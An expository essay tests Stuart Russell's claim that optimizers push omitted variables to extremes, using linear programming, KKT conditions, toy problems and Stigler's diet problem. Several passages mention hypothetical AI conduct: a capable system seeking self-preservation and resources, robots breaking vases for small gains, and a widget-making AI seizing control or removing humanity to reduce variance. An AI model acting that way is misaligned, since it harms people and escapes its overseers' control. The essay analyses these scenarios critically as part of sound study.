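# Corner solutions and the claim that optimizers push omitted variables to extremes

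## What Russell claimed and the terms needed to test it

Solving an optimization problem means finding the best choice that a set of limits allows, such as the cheapest diet that meets a person's needs or the portfolio with the highest expected return. In many such problems, the best choice puts at least one quantity at the end of its range, which mathematicians and economists call a corner solution. The cheapest adequate diet may contain no fruit, for example, and the portfolio with the highest expected return may hold a single asset.

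In 2014 Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, made a related claim about artificial intelligence: when the goal given to an optimizer (any procedure that searches for the best choice) leaves some things out, the optimizer will often push those things to extreme values. People who worry about AI have quoted him ever since. The claim is fundamentally mathematical, so anyone can check it for a particular optimizer once a few terms are defined.

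### A river with two variables

The *objective* is the function that an optimizer tries to maximize or minimize. A *constraint* is a rule that excludes some choices, and the *feasible set* is the set of choices that the constraints allow. *Optimal Inference for Distributed Detection* (2016) calls the feasible set the "constraint set" and the set of best choices the "solution set", which can have many members.

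Suppose a dam releases up to ten units of water a day, some to a farmer's fields and some to the river below. Let x be the water that reaches the fields and y the water that goes to the river. Neither can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed ten. Plotted with x along the bottom and y up the side, the feasible set is a triangle. Its three corners represent no water to either, ten units to the fields, and ten units to the river.

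The dam operator's only instruction is to make x as large as possible. The objective depends on x but not on y, so x is a *named variable* and y is an *omitted variable*. The best the operator can do is x = 10 and y = 0, which leaves the river dry even though no one wanted to harm it. This is a corner solution, with y at the bottom of its range. The limit on total water is a *binding constraint* because the solution uses all the water it allows.

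Now suppose the crops drown if they get too much water. The farmer's yield is 12x − x², which rises until x = 6 and falls after that. The operator sends six units to the fields and has four to spare. This creates a *tie*, because the yield is the same whether the river gets none of the spare units, all four, or any amount in between. Maximizing yield neither requires the operator to dry out the river nor prevents it.

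Now suppose the fields lie uphill and a waterwheel in the river lifts water to them. The farmer again wants as much water as possible. The operator leaves y of the 10 units in the river and diverts the other 10 − y. The wheel can lift a share y/10 of the diverted water, and the rest spills, so the fields receive y(10 − y)/10. They get 0.9 units when the river has either one unit or nine, and their maximum of 2.5 when it has five. The river ends up at half of its range. This is an *interior optimum*, meaning that the variable in question lies strictly between its limits.

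The objective ignores y in all three versions, but y ends at zero in one, anywhere from zero to four in another, and at five in the third. So where an omitted variable ends up depends on the rest of the problem, not just on its absence from the objective.

### The sentence and its occasion

Russell's claim came out of the discussion of a talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier, *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), which the website Edge.org published in November 2014. Lanier argued that the mythology around AI does more damage than the algorithms do. In response to the fear that AI will destroy people, he imagined cheap drones that kill at random. He argued that it hardly matters whether disaffected teenagers or an AI program direct them, because the danger lies in the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world. John Brockman, who introduced the talk, invited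 comments of up to 500 words.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) located the danger in a machine's objective. He worried that machines would make high-quality decisions, not that they would become conscious. "Quality" here refers to the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and that function may fail to match what people value. A capable enough system will also try to stay in existence and gather resources, whatever its task, because both help with the task. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) reproduces most of the passage around the claim.

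Russell described a system that optimizes a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them and k is smaller than n. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If one of those variables is something people care about, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell likened this to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, all stories in which people get what they asked for and regret it.

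Russell makes two claims. The first is mathematical: it concerns where variables end up, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about them. The second concerns harm, so testing it requires facts about what people value. A variable can reach its limit without anyone minding. For example, a dry river would be no loss on a planet without life. The mathematical claim comes first, and three of its words are imprecise.

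### "Unconstrained", "often" and "extreme"

In a textbook, "unconstrained" describes which choices are available. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that the feasible set of an unconstrained problem is the whole space, with no equations, inequalities or boundaries. Russell's claim fails if his word has this meaning. If neither the objective nor any constraint involves y, then every value of y is equally good, and y has no limit to go to because the number line has no ends.

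So Russell seems to have meant something else by "unconstrained". He most likely meant "absent from the objective", which makes the word a synonym for "remaining". He may instead have meant that the designers set no limit of their own on the variable, although the physical world still does. It's hard to tell which from the wording alone, but for most purposes it matters little. On both readings, the optimizer gains nothing by moving the omitted variable unless that variable shares some constraint with the named ones, as the river shares water with the fields.

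Russell's "often" is a claim about frequency, but he did not say which population of problems it covers. It might be all the problems one could write down, only the linear ones, or the tasks people actually give to machines, and there is no reason to expect the same frequency in each. Even a known frequency would be of little use to someone with one particular optimizer, who needs a list of conditions to check.

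"Extreme" causes the most trouble, partly because mathematicians use the word differently. In *Mathematical Analysis Volume II* (2023), the extreme values of a function are its maximum and minimum, which it can reach either on the boundary of a region or inside it. In that sense, every successful optimizer reaches an extreme value of its objective, but this implies nothing about y. For example, the waterwheel sends the most water it can to the fields while the river is in the middle of its range. Russell was talking about the values of the variables, for which "extreme" could mean at the end of the range or far from what is usual.

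A value can be at the end of its possible range without being far from its usual level, and the reverse is also possible. A closed tap is at the end of its range, but most taps are closed for most of the day. Five units of water is the middle of the river's range, but if the river has carried nine units for a century, five will look extreme to the people who fish in it. Russell's sentence does not specify a scale for deciding which values are extreme.

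### Russell's later versions

Russell (2019) restated the claim in plainer words in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers. He wrote that one common way a fixed objective goes wrong is by omitting something people care about, and that the optimal solution then often sets that thing to an extreme value. This version replaces "unconstrained" with "forgot to mention", which supports the first reading above. It keeps "often" and "extreme", and still gives no conditions for either.

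The book adds the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car takes this literally and reaches 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds that the car must keep to the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic to hold the maximum speed in between. It may also push other cars aside at the terminal. Eventually, Russell wrote, the passenger will have added enough considerations for the car to drive roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry.

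The example is persuasive, but whether its objective "depends on" speed is a matter of how the problem is written. The passenger's objective is travel time, and the passenger never mentioned speed. Yet on a given route at a steady speed, time is distance divided by speed. *Mathematical Analysis Volume II* shows the standard way to shorten a problem like this, which is to solve a constraint for one variable and substitute the result into the objective. Here, that substitution removes time from the problem and puts speed in the objective. Speed is therefore an omitted variable in only one of the two versions, though the car goes at 180 miles per hour in both. The extreme can't result from the objective containing only k of the n variables; it occurs because driving faster shortens the trip.

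Russell gave more or less this reason a year later in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker objected that the frightening scenarios all involve a machine with a single goal, and that engineers don't build even simple machines that way. A car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He added that engineers test things before they hand over control. Russell replied that several goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures, so the number of goals makes no difference. An objective with a thousand terms would still lack perhaps a million others that never occurred to anyone. No list of human values mentions the color of the sky, for example, but people would be upset if somebody changed it.

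Russell went on to say that the optimizer exploits the missing terms. Typically, and "under fairly general algebraic conditions", it sets them to extreme values because doing so improves the result on the listed goals. This is the most informative version of the claim because it supplies a mechanism that can be tested. If pushing the omitted variable would not improve the objective, the argument gives no reason to expect an extreme. The operator whose crops need six units of water gains nothing from drying the river out, so on Russell's account the objective gives no reason to do it, although whatever breaks the tie between equally good solutions might still lead to that result.

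In the best-known public argument over the claim, Russell did not say what the algebraic conditions are. Pinker didn't ask, and returned to whether anyone would build such a machine and put it in charge of anything.

Russell has also argued for concern about AI without claiming that optimizers push omitted variables to extremes. In an essay for Edge, for example, he warns of machines whose utility function is badly aligned with human values, using the stock example of a machine that turns all available matter into paper clips. In *Human Compatible*, he responds to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replies that if the optimal plan causes problems for people, the goals must have left out something people value. Here he infers an omission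 from the harm, which doesn't show that an omission leads to an extreme value, so the 2014 claim needs separate support.

Others have tried to supply some. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS described one attempt, a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about incomplete objectives, as an effort to give the ideas in *Human Compatible* a concrete theoretical model.

### How readers took it

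In 2014 a reader in an online group reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI, quoted Russell's sentence as a concise mathematical description of "perverse instantiation". This is Bostrom's term for a machine that meets its goal as literally stated, but in a way its designers never intended. The reader asked whether there was more information about this happening in practice.

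Mostly, though, people quoted the sentence. AI Impacts included it in a summary of Russell's overall view of AI risk. Writers on forums about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, opened posts with it, and one presented it as a summary of the control problem, changing Russell's "often" to "typically". These uses show how widely the sentence has spread without anyone attaching conditions to it, but they aren't evidence for the claim.

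*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, opens with Russell's sentence and calls it "not immediately obvious". The post grants that extremes are likely when a system maximizes or minimizes a named variable to the point where it takes unusual values, but questions whether they are likely when the system only has to bring the variable to some plausible value. For example, an AI that has to make as many widgets as possible, or even a fixed 10,000, gains from having more control over the world. An AI that has to make 15, or somewhere between 20 and 30, would seem to have much less to gain. The farmer with the six units of water illustrates the same point, which is right as far as it goes. But holding a number steady is also a kind of optimization, and the post's title warns that it can be dangerous too.

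Another forum post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, goes further. Its writer once thought the claim was obviously true but came to think it was probably false of the real world, mainly because a real agent is uncertain about its surroundings. The writer also objected, fairly, that "extreme values" isn't well defined.

A commenter on *AGI is likely to be cautious* objected that Russell's statement rests on a straightforward claim from optimization theory, which the post had not addressed. The post's writer accepted the criticism but could not find the claim in a quick online search or a skim of Boyd's *Convex Optimization*, a standard textbook. The writer asked for a reference and was willing to assume in the meantime that the result held for classical problems, in which one maximizes a fixed function subject to inequalities.

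That was probably too generous. The waterwheel is a classical problem of this sort, with two variables and a fixed function, and its omitted variable settles between its extremes. The commenter did have a point, because some theorems in optimization theory put solutions at corners. But those theorems have conditions, the best known being that the objective and the constraints are linear. Russell's sentence has no conditions, so readers shouldn't expect to find it in a textbook.

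Someone examining a particular optimizer should therefore ask first whether the omitted variable affects the best value the objective can reach, and then whether the problem is linear. The next questions are what scale defines an extreme value, whether curvature or penalties keep the variable away from its limits, and how ties are broken. The complications from time, learned objectives and uncertain data follow. Whether the extreme value does any harm is a separate question that can wait until the others are answered.

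## Checking whether the omitted variable affects what the objective can reach

An objective that ignores y gives every value of y the same score as long as x stays the same, so it doesn't favor extreme values of y. Similarly, a traveler who is indifferent to the color of a rental car won't ask for the brightest one. But if the orange car is a cent cheaper, the traveler will take it, because they have no color preference to outweigh the saving.

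*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning, describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase. The paper argues that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment may express indifference to the rest, so the robot might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* gives a similar example in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If the vase were on a high shelf, out of the way, a robot with the same objective would be just as indifferent to it but would have no reason to touch it.

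### The best-reachable value

We can check whether moving y would help by fixing y at one value and finding the highest score the optimizer can reach by changing everything else. This score is the *best-reachable value*, written V(y). Repeating this for every possible y gives a curve, and an optimizer that is free to choose y will choose a value where the curve is highest.

If the farmer wants as much water as possible, V(y) = 10 − y, which falls as y increases. If too much water drowns the crops, V(y) stays at 36 until more than four units go to the river, and then falls. The waterwheel's curve, y(10 − y)/10, has a single peak at y = 5.

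Splitting one choice into two stages like this doesn't change the best score. UC Berkeley's *EECS 127/227AT Quiz03* (2026), from a course on optimization in engineering, proves that minimizing over two variables in either order gives the same best value, whatever the shape of the objective. The same is true of maximizing. But the proof assumes that the choice of y never restricts the choice of x, which isn't true of the river. We can still apply the proof by allowing every combination of x and y and scoring the impossible ones as minus infinity. No optimizer will choose those, and the link between x and y is then part of the objective instead of a constraint.

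The curve shows where the best choices are. It doesn't describe how an algorithm finds them, since many optimizers adjust x and y together and never compute V.

If V only falls as y grows, y goes to the bottom of its range, and if V only rises, y goes to the top. If V has a single peak inside the range, y settles there. If V is flat, the objective doesn't determine y, so its value depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. An omitted variable is *coupled* when its value affects, through the constraints, how high the objective can go. Russell's mechanism, in which the optimizer exploits the missing terms to improve the listed ones, requires a coupled variable. For the variable to reach an extreme, V must also be highest at one end of the range.

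How steeply V rises or falls doesn't affect what an exact maximizer chooses. It will give up all of y to improve x by one part in a million, just as the traveler will take the orange car to save a cent.

### Four problems with the same objective

In each of these problems the optimizer maximizes x, and y can take any value from 0 to 10. Only the other constraints differ.

| Other constraints | V(y) | Where y ends up |
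|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 10 | 10 | Anywhere from 0 to 10 |
| x + y ≤ 10 | 10 − y | 0 |
| x ≤ y and x ≤ 10 | y | 10 |
| x ≤ y and x ≤ 10 − y | The smaller of y and 10 − y | 5 |

When the only constraint is x ≤ 10, y has no effect on how large x can get, so any value of y will do.

The constraint x + y ≤ 10 fits a student who has ten hours left before an exam and wants to study for as many of them as possible. Each hour of sleep, y, leaves one less hour for studying, x, so the student doesn't sleep. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) builds this competition into its model, where everything people value counts toward a single constraint.

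When the constraints are x ≤ y and x ≤ 10, y supplies something that x needs. Suppose a baker wants to make as many loaves as possible, each loaf takes a kilo of flour, and the oven holds ten loaves. The shop has ten kilos of flour for sale. The baker's instructions don't mention the cost of flour, so the baker buys all ten kilos.

Oven temperature fits the last row. Let y be the setting on a dial from 0 to 10, and x the amount of bread fit to eat. Too little heat leaves the dough raw, which limits x to y, and too much burns it, which limits x to 10 − y. A setting of five therefore allows the most edible bread. The baker's objective ignores temperature just as the student's ignores sleep, but moving the dial either way from five would spoil some bread.

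Small changes to these problems can change the answer. If the oven holds only six loaves, V rises until the baker has six kilos of flour and is flat after that because the oven becomes the bottleneck, so any purchase from six kilos to ten is optimal.

V can also dip in the middle. Cooked food keeps for days in a refrigerator and for hours on a hot serving plate, but it spoils faster at room temperature. A cook who wants it to keep as long as possible will choose the cold end of the range, even though V falls and then rises with temperature. A V that only rises or only falls is therefore enough to send y to a limit, but it isn't necessary.

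Checking omitted variables one at a time can miss a coupling. Suppose a power station can run at full output on either wood or coal, and its operators want as much electricity as possible. If they fix wood at zero, coal makes up the difference, and if they fix coal at zero, wood does. V is therefore flat for each fuel separately. But if they fix both at zero, the station produces no electricity, so the two fuels are coupled as a pair. When one variable can substitute for another, an examiner has to vary them together.

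Uncertainty can reveal a coupling that a fixed target seems to rule out. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* returns to the AI that has to make 15 widgets and gives it a score of −(v − 15)², where v is the number it makes. If random events disturb production, the expected score is

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

Even when the average is exactly 15, the AI can raise its score by reducing the variance. Spare capacity and control of the supply chain would both help, so V rises with each of them. The post extends this reasoning to removing most of humanity as a source of disturbance. But the formula supports only the claim that the AI would seek more control. How far it would go depends on when more control stops reducing the variance or begins to cause disturbances of its own.

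### Walls, pressures and shadow prices

Drawing the whole curve means solving the problem many times, but the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions test a single candidate solution using the constraints that bind there. William Karush stated them in a master's thesis in 1939, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in 1951.

*First Order Optimality Conditions for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (Hauser, 2005) explains the conditions with a ball on a frictionless surface. The ball rolls downhill until walls hold it still. Each wall represents a constraint and can only push the ball at a right angle to its surface, back into the feasible set. A wall that the ball isn't touching exerts no force.

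Optimizing with an omitted variable y is like letting a ball roll on a floor that slopes down toward larger x but is level in the y direction. Gravity pulls the ball toward larger x and never sideways, because the objective does not depend on y. Only a wall, which represents a constraint, can push it sideways. In the kettle problem, the wall at x = 10 runs straight across the slope, so the ball stops wherever it hits.

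The student's constraint is an angled wall that pushes the ball back up the slope and toward smaller y, so the ball slides along it until another wall stops it at y = 0. The wall for the baker's flour slants the other way, so the ball slides to y = 10. With the oven dial, two slanted walls form a notch, and the ball stops at the point of the notch because the sideways pushes cancel. An omitted variable can end up inside its range only if the sideways pushes cancel or there are none.

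Each constraint has a *multiplier*, a number that measures how hard the constraint pushes against the objective. The KKT conditions require that the candidate satisfies every constraint, that no multiplier is negative, and that any constraint that doesn't bind has a multiplier of zero. For each variable, the constraints' pushes must also balance the objective's. Each constraint can be read as a limit on use. In x + y ≤ 10, each unit of y uses one unit of the limit. In x ≤ y, which can be rewritten as x − y ≤ 0, each unit of y uses minus one unit, so it supplies one.

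For a named variable, balance means that the slope of the objective equals the total push from the walls. The objective has no slope in the direction of an omitted variable, so for y the balance is

0 = λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + …

Here each λ is the multiplier on a constraint, and each a is how much of that constraint's limit one unit of y uses up. The sum includes the limits on y itself.

Suppose the student sleeps for three hours and studies for seven. Only x + y ≤ 10 binds. The balance equation for x requires this constraint's multiplier to be 1, but the equation for y requires it to be 0, so this can't be the best choice. At y = 0, the rule that sleep can't be negative also binds, and its multiplier lets both equations hold. For the oven dial, the two equations are 1 = λ₁ + λ₂ and 0 = −λ₁ + λ₂. Both multipliers are therefore ½, and the dial can stay at five.

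Multipliers also have an economic meaning. Queen Mary University of London's *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* considers a firm that makes goods from raw materials. The multiplier for a material is the extra profit per additional unit of it, so it is also the most the firm would pay for that unit. Economists call this the *shadow price*. A material the firm has left over has a shadow price of zero.

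For the farmer who wants as much water as possible, the shadow price of water is 1, because an eleventh unit would add one unit to the fields. For the farmer whose crops need only six units, it is zero. With the waterwheel, the shadow price is 0.5. At the best choice, leaving more water in the river reduces the fields' supply by 0.5 per unit because the operator diverts less, but adds 0.5 per unit because the wheel lifts a larger share. If the river had only two units, leaving more there would add 0.8 per unit and remove only 0.2, so the operator would leave more.

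The slope of V is this difference between the gain and the loss in the objective from raising y slightly. If the gain still exceeds the loss at the top of y's range, y stays at the top, and if the loss exceeds the gain at the bottom, y stays at the bottom. Many optimization programs report shadow prices along with the solution, so an analyst can often see the rate at which the objective would improve if an omitted variable's limit were loosened.

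The KKT conditions have two weaknesses that V avoids. One is that a point can meet the conditions without being the best. Hauser works through a minimization problem in which four points satisfy them but only one is the minimum. Similarly, V is lowest at the temperature where the cook's food spoils fastest. If the curve is smooth, its slope there is zero, so the worst possible temperature also meets the conditions.

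Convex problems don't have this weakness. In a convex minimization problem, the objective curves upward like a bowl or is flat, and a straight line between any two feasible points stays inside the feasible set. Rosenberg's *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe’s Convex Optimization* condenses the textbook that *AGI is likely to be cautious* searched for Russell's claim, and it includes a proof that, in a convex problem with smooth functions, any point satisfying the KKT conditions is optimal.

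The other weakness is that the best point can fail the conditions. Hauser notes that the picture of the ball breaks down when two walls touch without crossing properly. Suppose y can't be negative and can't exceed (1 − x)³. The largest possible x is 1, which requires y = 0. At that point both walls run parallel to the x-axis, so they can push only in the y direction, and nothing balances the pull toward larger x. No set of multipliers satisfies the conditions, even though the solution is correct. V(y), which is 1 minus the cube root of y, still gives the answer because it falls as y grows, so y goes to zero. Hauser excludes such cases by requiring that no binding constraint pushes in a direction that the others could produce in combination.

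### When the omitted variable has no limits

If y has no upper or lower limit, its best value can still be finite when V has a peak, as it would in the waterwheel example, but no value of y is best if V only rises or only falls. For example, let x be the amount a person spends this month and y their bank balance at the end of it, with x + y ≤ 10. The most they can spend is V(y) = 10 − y, which grows without limit as the balance falls if the bank puts no limit on overdrafts. Whatever debt the person plans to take on, a little more would let them spend a little more, so no best choice exists.

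This can happen even when the objective has an upper limit. Suppose an accountant wants a figure to be correct, and each check halves the chance that an error remains. Every additional check raises the chance that the figure is correct, which approaches 100% but never reaches it. Rosenberg distinguishes the *optimal value*, which is the best score that feasible choices reach or approach, from an *optimal point*, which is a choice that achieves it. The accountant's problem has an optimal value of 100% but no optimal point.

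*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* mentions a more dramatic version in which an AI takes over the world and builds cameras to make sure it has made exactly 15 widgets. The post concedes that some people find such scenarios extreme. The accountant example shows that the underlying problem is ordinary, although any person would soon find the gain from another check too small to bother with.

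Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that omitted variables fall to their lowest values applies only when the optimization settles, and they allow that it may never settle. In practice, something eventually stops y even if the model sets no limit, such as when the bank refuses a payment or the accountant reaches a deadline. So if a variable is unlimited in a model, the designers have usually left out a constraint, and an optimizer acting on the world may push y until it reaches a limit they never considered.

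### What to ask of a real system

For any omitted variable in a real system, an examiner can first ask what it uses up or supplies that the named variables need. The examiner can then ask whether either effect is monotone, meaning it goes in only one direction across the whole range the optimizer can reach.

Suppose a company uses software to plan its couriers' days, and the objective is to deliver as many parcels as possible. The omitted variable is rest. Its effect on driving time is monotone, since every minute of rest is a minute off the road. Rest also keeps couriers alert, which prevents wrong turns and crashes, but this benefit fades after the first half hour or so. V probably rises at first and then falls. If so, the best schedule includes some rest even though rest isn't part of the objective.

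This works only if the software's model includes the effect of rest on alertness. If the model represents rest only as lost time, V as the model computes it falls throughout as rest increases, and the software schedules no rest, even if tired couriers then deliver fewer parcels. The examiner has to check what y uses and supplies in the model as well as in the world, because the software uses the model to choose y.

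The range of values observed also matters. A dam operator who had only left between one and four units of water beside the waterwheel would see the fields gain from every extra unit, and might conclude that more is always better, though the reverse happens at five. Similarly, in the widget example, conventional, efficient and innovative factories make 10, 15 and 30 widgets, while an AI that dominates the industry makes 10,000. Someone who had studied only the factories would have little idea how much an AI could gain from more control.

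If the optimizer can be rerun, the examiner can measure V directly. The company could fix rest at zero, 20, 40 and 60 minutes, let the software plan everything else, and compare the number of parcels in each plan. If the number falls with each increase in rest, the software will leave out rest once it is no longer fixed.

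## Recognizing linear problems, whose solutions lie at corners

A large class of problems is *linear*, meaning that the objective multiplies each variable by a fixed number and adds up the results, and each constraint compares a sum of this kind with a fixed limit. When a linear problem has a best solution, it nearly always has one at a corner of the feasible set. This theorem narrows down where the best solution lies before anyone measures V, and it is the closest result in optimization theory to Russell's claim.

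All four problems in the earlier table are linear. The waterwheel problem with output y(10 − y)/10 and the farm problem with yield 12x − x² are not, because both formulas are quadratic.

In a linear problem, every unit of a variable adds the same amount to the objective and uses up the same amount of each limit, whatever the values of the other variables. Fractions must also be possible. A van with room for two and a half pianos can carry only two, which leaves it short of its limit.

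A problem counts as linear when the optimizer's model of it is linear. People often build linear models of situations that are only roughly linear, because computers can solve very large linear models. In its lecture notes on the subject, Columbia University advises anyone who does this to ask whether the assumptions hold and whether the solution makes sense.

### Why some corner is always among the best choices

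If linear constraints bound the feasible region in every direction, the region is a *polytope*, which is a polygon in two dimensions and a solid with flat faces in three. A *vertex* is a feasible point that doesn't lie on a line segment between two other feasible points. The fundamental theorem of linear programming states that if a linear objective has a best value over a polytope, some vertex attains it.

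The proof starts from any best point and slides it to a vertex without lowering the score:

1. Suppose a best point is not a vertex. Then it lies between two other feasible points, so some straight line through it has room to move in both directions.
2. A linear score changes at a constant rate along a straight line. If it rose in one direction, moving that way would improve on the best point, which is impossible. The score must therefore be the same all along the line.
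3. Slide the point along the line until a new constraint stops it. Something must, because the polytope is bounded. The constraints that were binding at the start still bind, since any that changed along the line would have blocked one of the two directions from the outset.
4. If the new point isn't a vertex either, repeat. Each slide adds a binding constraint, and there are only so many constraints, so the sliding has to end. It can end only at a vertex.

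Queen Mary University of London's *Solutions of Linear Programs* gives a similar proof. The theorem shows only that at least one vertex is optimal. In the first problem in the earlier table, the proof moves y to 0 or 10, but the objective doesn't require this.

MIT's *Week 2 Lecture Notes* show that even if the feasible set is unbounded, as long as it contains no straight line that is endless in both directions, either the objective can improve forever, as it does for the person with the unlimited overdraft, or some vertex is best. Any problem in which no variable can be negative meets this condition. A problem in x and y whose only constraint is x ≤ 10 doesn't, because y can increase or decrease without limit, and its feasible set has no vertices.

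### Objectives with increasing returns

The best solution also lies at a corner when each extra unit is worth more than the one before. Suppose a music student has ten hours a week to divide between the violin and the piano, and the objective is to maximize a² + b², where a and b are the hours spent on each. Five hours on each scores 50, while ten hours on either one scores 100.

This objective is *convex*, meaning that a mixture of two choices never scores more than the matching weighted average of their scores. A short argument from Queen Mary University of London extends the theorem to convex objectives. Every point in the feasible set is a mixture of vertices, so its score can't exceed the matching weighted average of the vertices' scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so one of those vertices must score at least as high as the point.

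The German mathematician Heinz Bauer proved a much more general version in 1958. *Extension of the Bauer's Maximum Principle for Compact Metrizable Sets* (2018) states this result, Bauer's maximum principle, in full. It applies to a function on a nonempty, convex, compact set. In ordinary space, a compact set is bounded and includes its edges. The function must be convex. It must also be upper semicontinuous, which means that its value can't approach a high level near a point and then drop at the point itself. Under these conditions, the function reaches its maximum at some vertex. This holds even in many problems with infinitely many variables, such as choosing the shape of a curve.

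Bauer's principle is about maximizing a bowl-shaped function, whose highest point is on the rim. The convex problems in Rosenberg's summary minimize such a function, and the bottom of a bowl can be anywhere. The principle applies to minimizing costs only if the cost function is shaped like an upside-down bowl. For example, a buyer whose suppliers all offer bulk discounts can minimize the bill by ordering everything from one of them.

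The feasible set may also have curved sides. On a round disc, every point of the rim is a vertex by the definition above, but only four of those points have a coordinate at its minimum or maximum. With curved sides, you can therefore infer little about any single variable from the fact that a solution is at a vertex.

*Extension of the Bauer's Maximum Principle for Compact Metrizable Sets* also proves that an arbitrarily small change to a convex objective can break any tie, leaving a single best vertex. But an objective that omits y gives it a weight of exactly zero, which is the sort of coincidence that produces ties.

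### Why most variables end up at zero

Suppose a potter earns $3 for each bowl and $2 for each jug. Each piece takes a kilo of clay, and a bowl takes one hour to make while a jug takes three. The potter has four kilos of clay and six hours. Fractions are allowed, because the potter can finish a half-made jug the next day. If a is the number of bowls and b the number of jugs, the problem is to maximize 3a + 2b subject to a + b ≤ 4, a + 3b ≤ 6, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

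We can find the vertices by treating the spare clay and spare hours as variables, along with the numbers of bowls and jugs. The clay used for bowls, the clay used for jugs and the spare clay must add up to four kilos, and the hours spent on bowls, the hours spent on jugs and the spare hours must add up to six. That gives two equations with four unknowns. Setting any two unknowns to zero leaves two equations that determine the other two. The result is a *basic solution*, and there are six ways to choose which pair to set to zero.

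| Set to zero | Bowls | Jugs | Spare clay | Spare hours | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowls and jugs | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | $0 |
| Bowls and spare clay | 0 | 4 | 0 | −6 | Impossible |
| Bowls and spare hours | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | $4 |
| Jugs and spare clay | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | $12 |
| Jugs and spare hours | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Impossible |
| Spare clay and spare hours | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $11 |

The two impossible rows use more clay or time than the potter has. The other four are the vertices of the feasible set, and the best is four bowls and no jugs.

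With m constraints of this kind, a basic solution has at most m nonzero entries, however many variables there are. Since the possible basic solutions are exactly the vertices, some best solution also has at most m nonzero entries. If the potter had two hundred designs competing for the same clay and hours, some best plan would use at most two of them and leave at least 198 at exactly zero.

So in a linear problem with many variables and few constraints, most of the variables are at a limit at any vertex. This supports Russell's "often", but the effect doesn't depend on the objective omitting those variables. The potter's objective includes jugs, at $2 each, and the potter still makes none.

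### How a small change can make the solution jump

The potter makes no jugs because they would displace bowls that earn more. Clay is the bottleneck up to the first jug, which displaces one bowl. After that, time is the bottleneck, and each jug displaces three bowls. A jug that earns less than one bowl isn't worth making. If a jug earns between $3 and $9, the potter should make one jug and three bowls. If it earns more than $9, the potter should make two jugs and no bowls.

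Between these thresholds, the profit on a jug has no effect on the plan. It can rise from zero to $2.99 and the best plan still includes no jugs, but at $3.01 the best plan includes a whole one. At exactly $3, four bowls earn $12, as do three bowls and a jug, or any mixture of the two plans. Near that price, an error of a cent or two in the accounts could change which plan is chosen.

Omitting jugs from the objective amounts to setting their profit at zero, which produces the same plan as setting it at $2.99. Someone who sees only the finished pots can't tell whether the potter forgot about jugs or found them slightly less profitable than bowls. Even if the plan stays the same through several small price changes, the next one may change it.

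### The cheapest adequate diet

In 1945 the economist George Stigler published an estimate of the cheapest diet that would keep a person healthy for a year. He had prices for 77 foods and minimum amounts for calories and eight nutrients. He knew of no direct way to minimize a linear function under linear constraints, so he eliminated foods that were worse in every respect than some combination of others, then tried combinations of the rest. At 1939 prices, his diet cost $39.93 and consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans.

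The mathematician George Dantzig found a direct way two years later. His *simplex method* starts at one vertex and keeps moving along edges to better ones until no neighboring vertex is better. It could solve the potter's problem by starting with no pots and moving to four bowls. Checking every basic solution of Stigler's problem was infeasible, because its 77 foods and nine surpluses give about 460 billion ways to choose nine of the 86 variables.

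Cottle, Johnson and Wets write in *George B. Dantzig (1914–2005)* that mathematicians already knew that some vertex is optimal, and that Dantzig at first set his method aside because he expected it to be too slow. They report a rule of thumb that the method takes about one and a half steps per constraint, which would be 13 or 14 steps for Stigler's diet problem.

In a 1990 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), Dantzig described the first large test of the method. In the fall of 1947, nine clerks with hand-operated calculators spent a total of about 120 working days on Stigler's data. They found that the optimal diet cost $39.69, only 24 cents less than Stigler's. It replaced his evaporated milk with beef liver and kept his other four foods.

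Smith (1961) notes that nine constraints limit the diet to nine foods. The optimal diet used five, so the other 72 were at zero. Barring coincidences, the remaining four nonzero variables were surpluses, the amounts by which the diet exceeded the minimum for a nutrient.

Each of those 72 foods had a price, so the objective included them all, but it left out the pleasure of eating. Stigler found that low-cost diets designed by dieticians cost two or three times as much as his, because dieticians also considered taste, variety and the prestige of different foods. He insisted that nobody was recommending his diet, and pointed out that a slightly larger budget would buy much more variety.

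Some foods were absent for a simpler reason. Stigler's list excluded nuts, fresh fish and almost all fresh fruit, so the diet couldn't have included them at any price.

The diet also jumped, as the potter's plan does. Evaporated milk and dried navy beans became more expensive during the Second World War, and Stigler replaced both with other foods in his diet for 1944.

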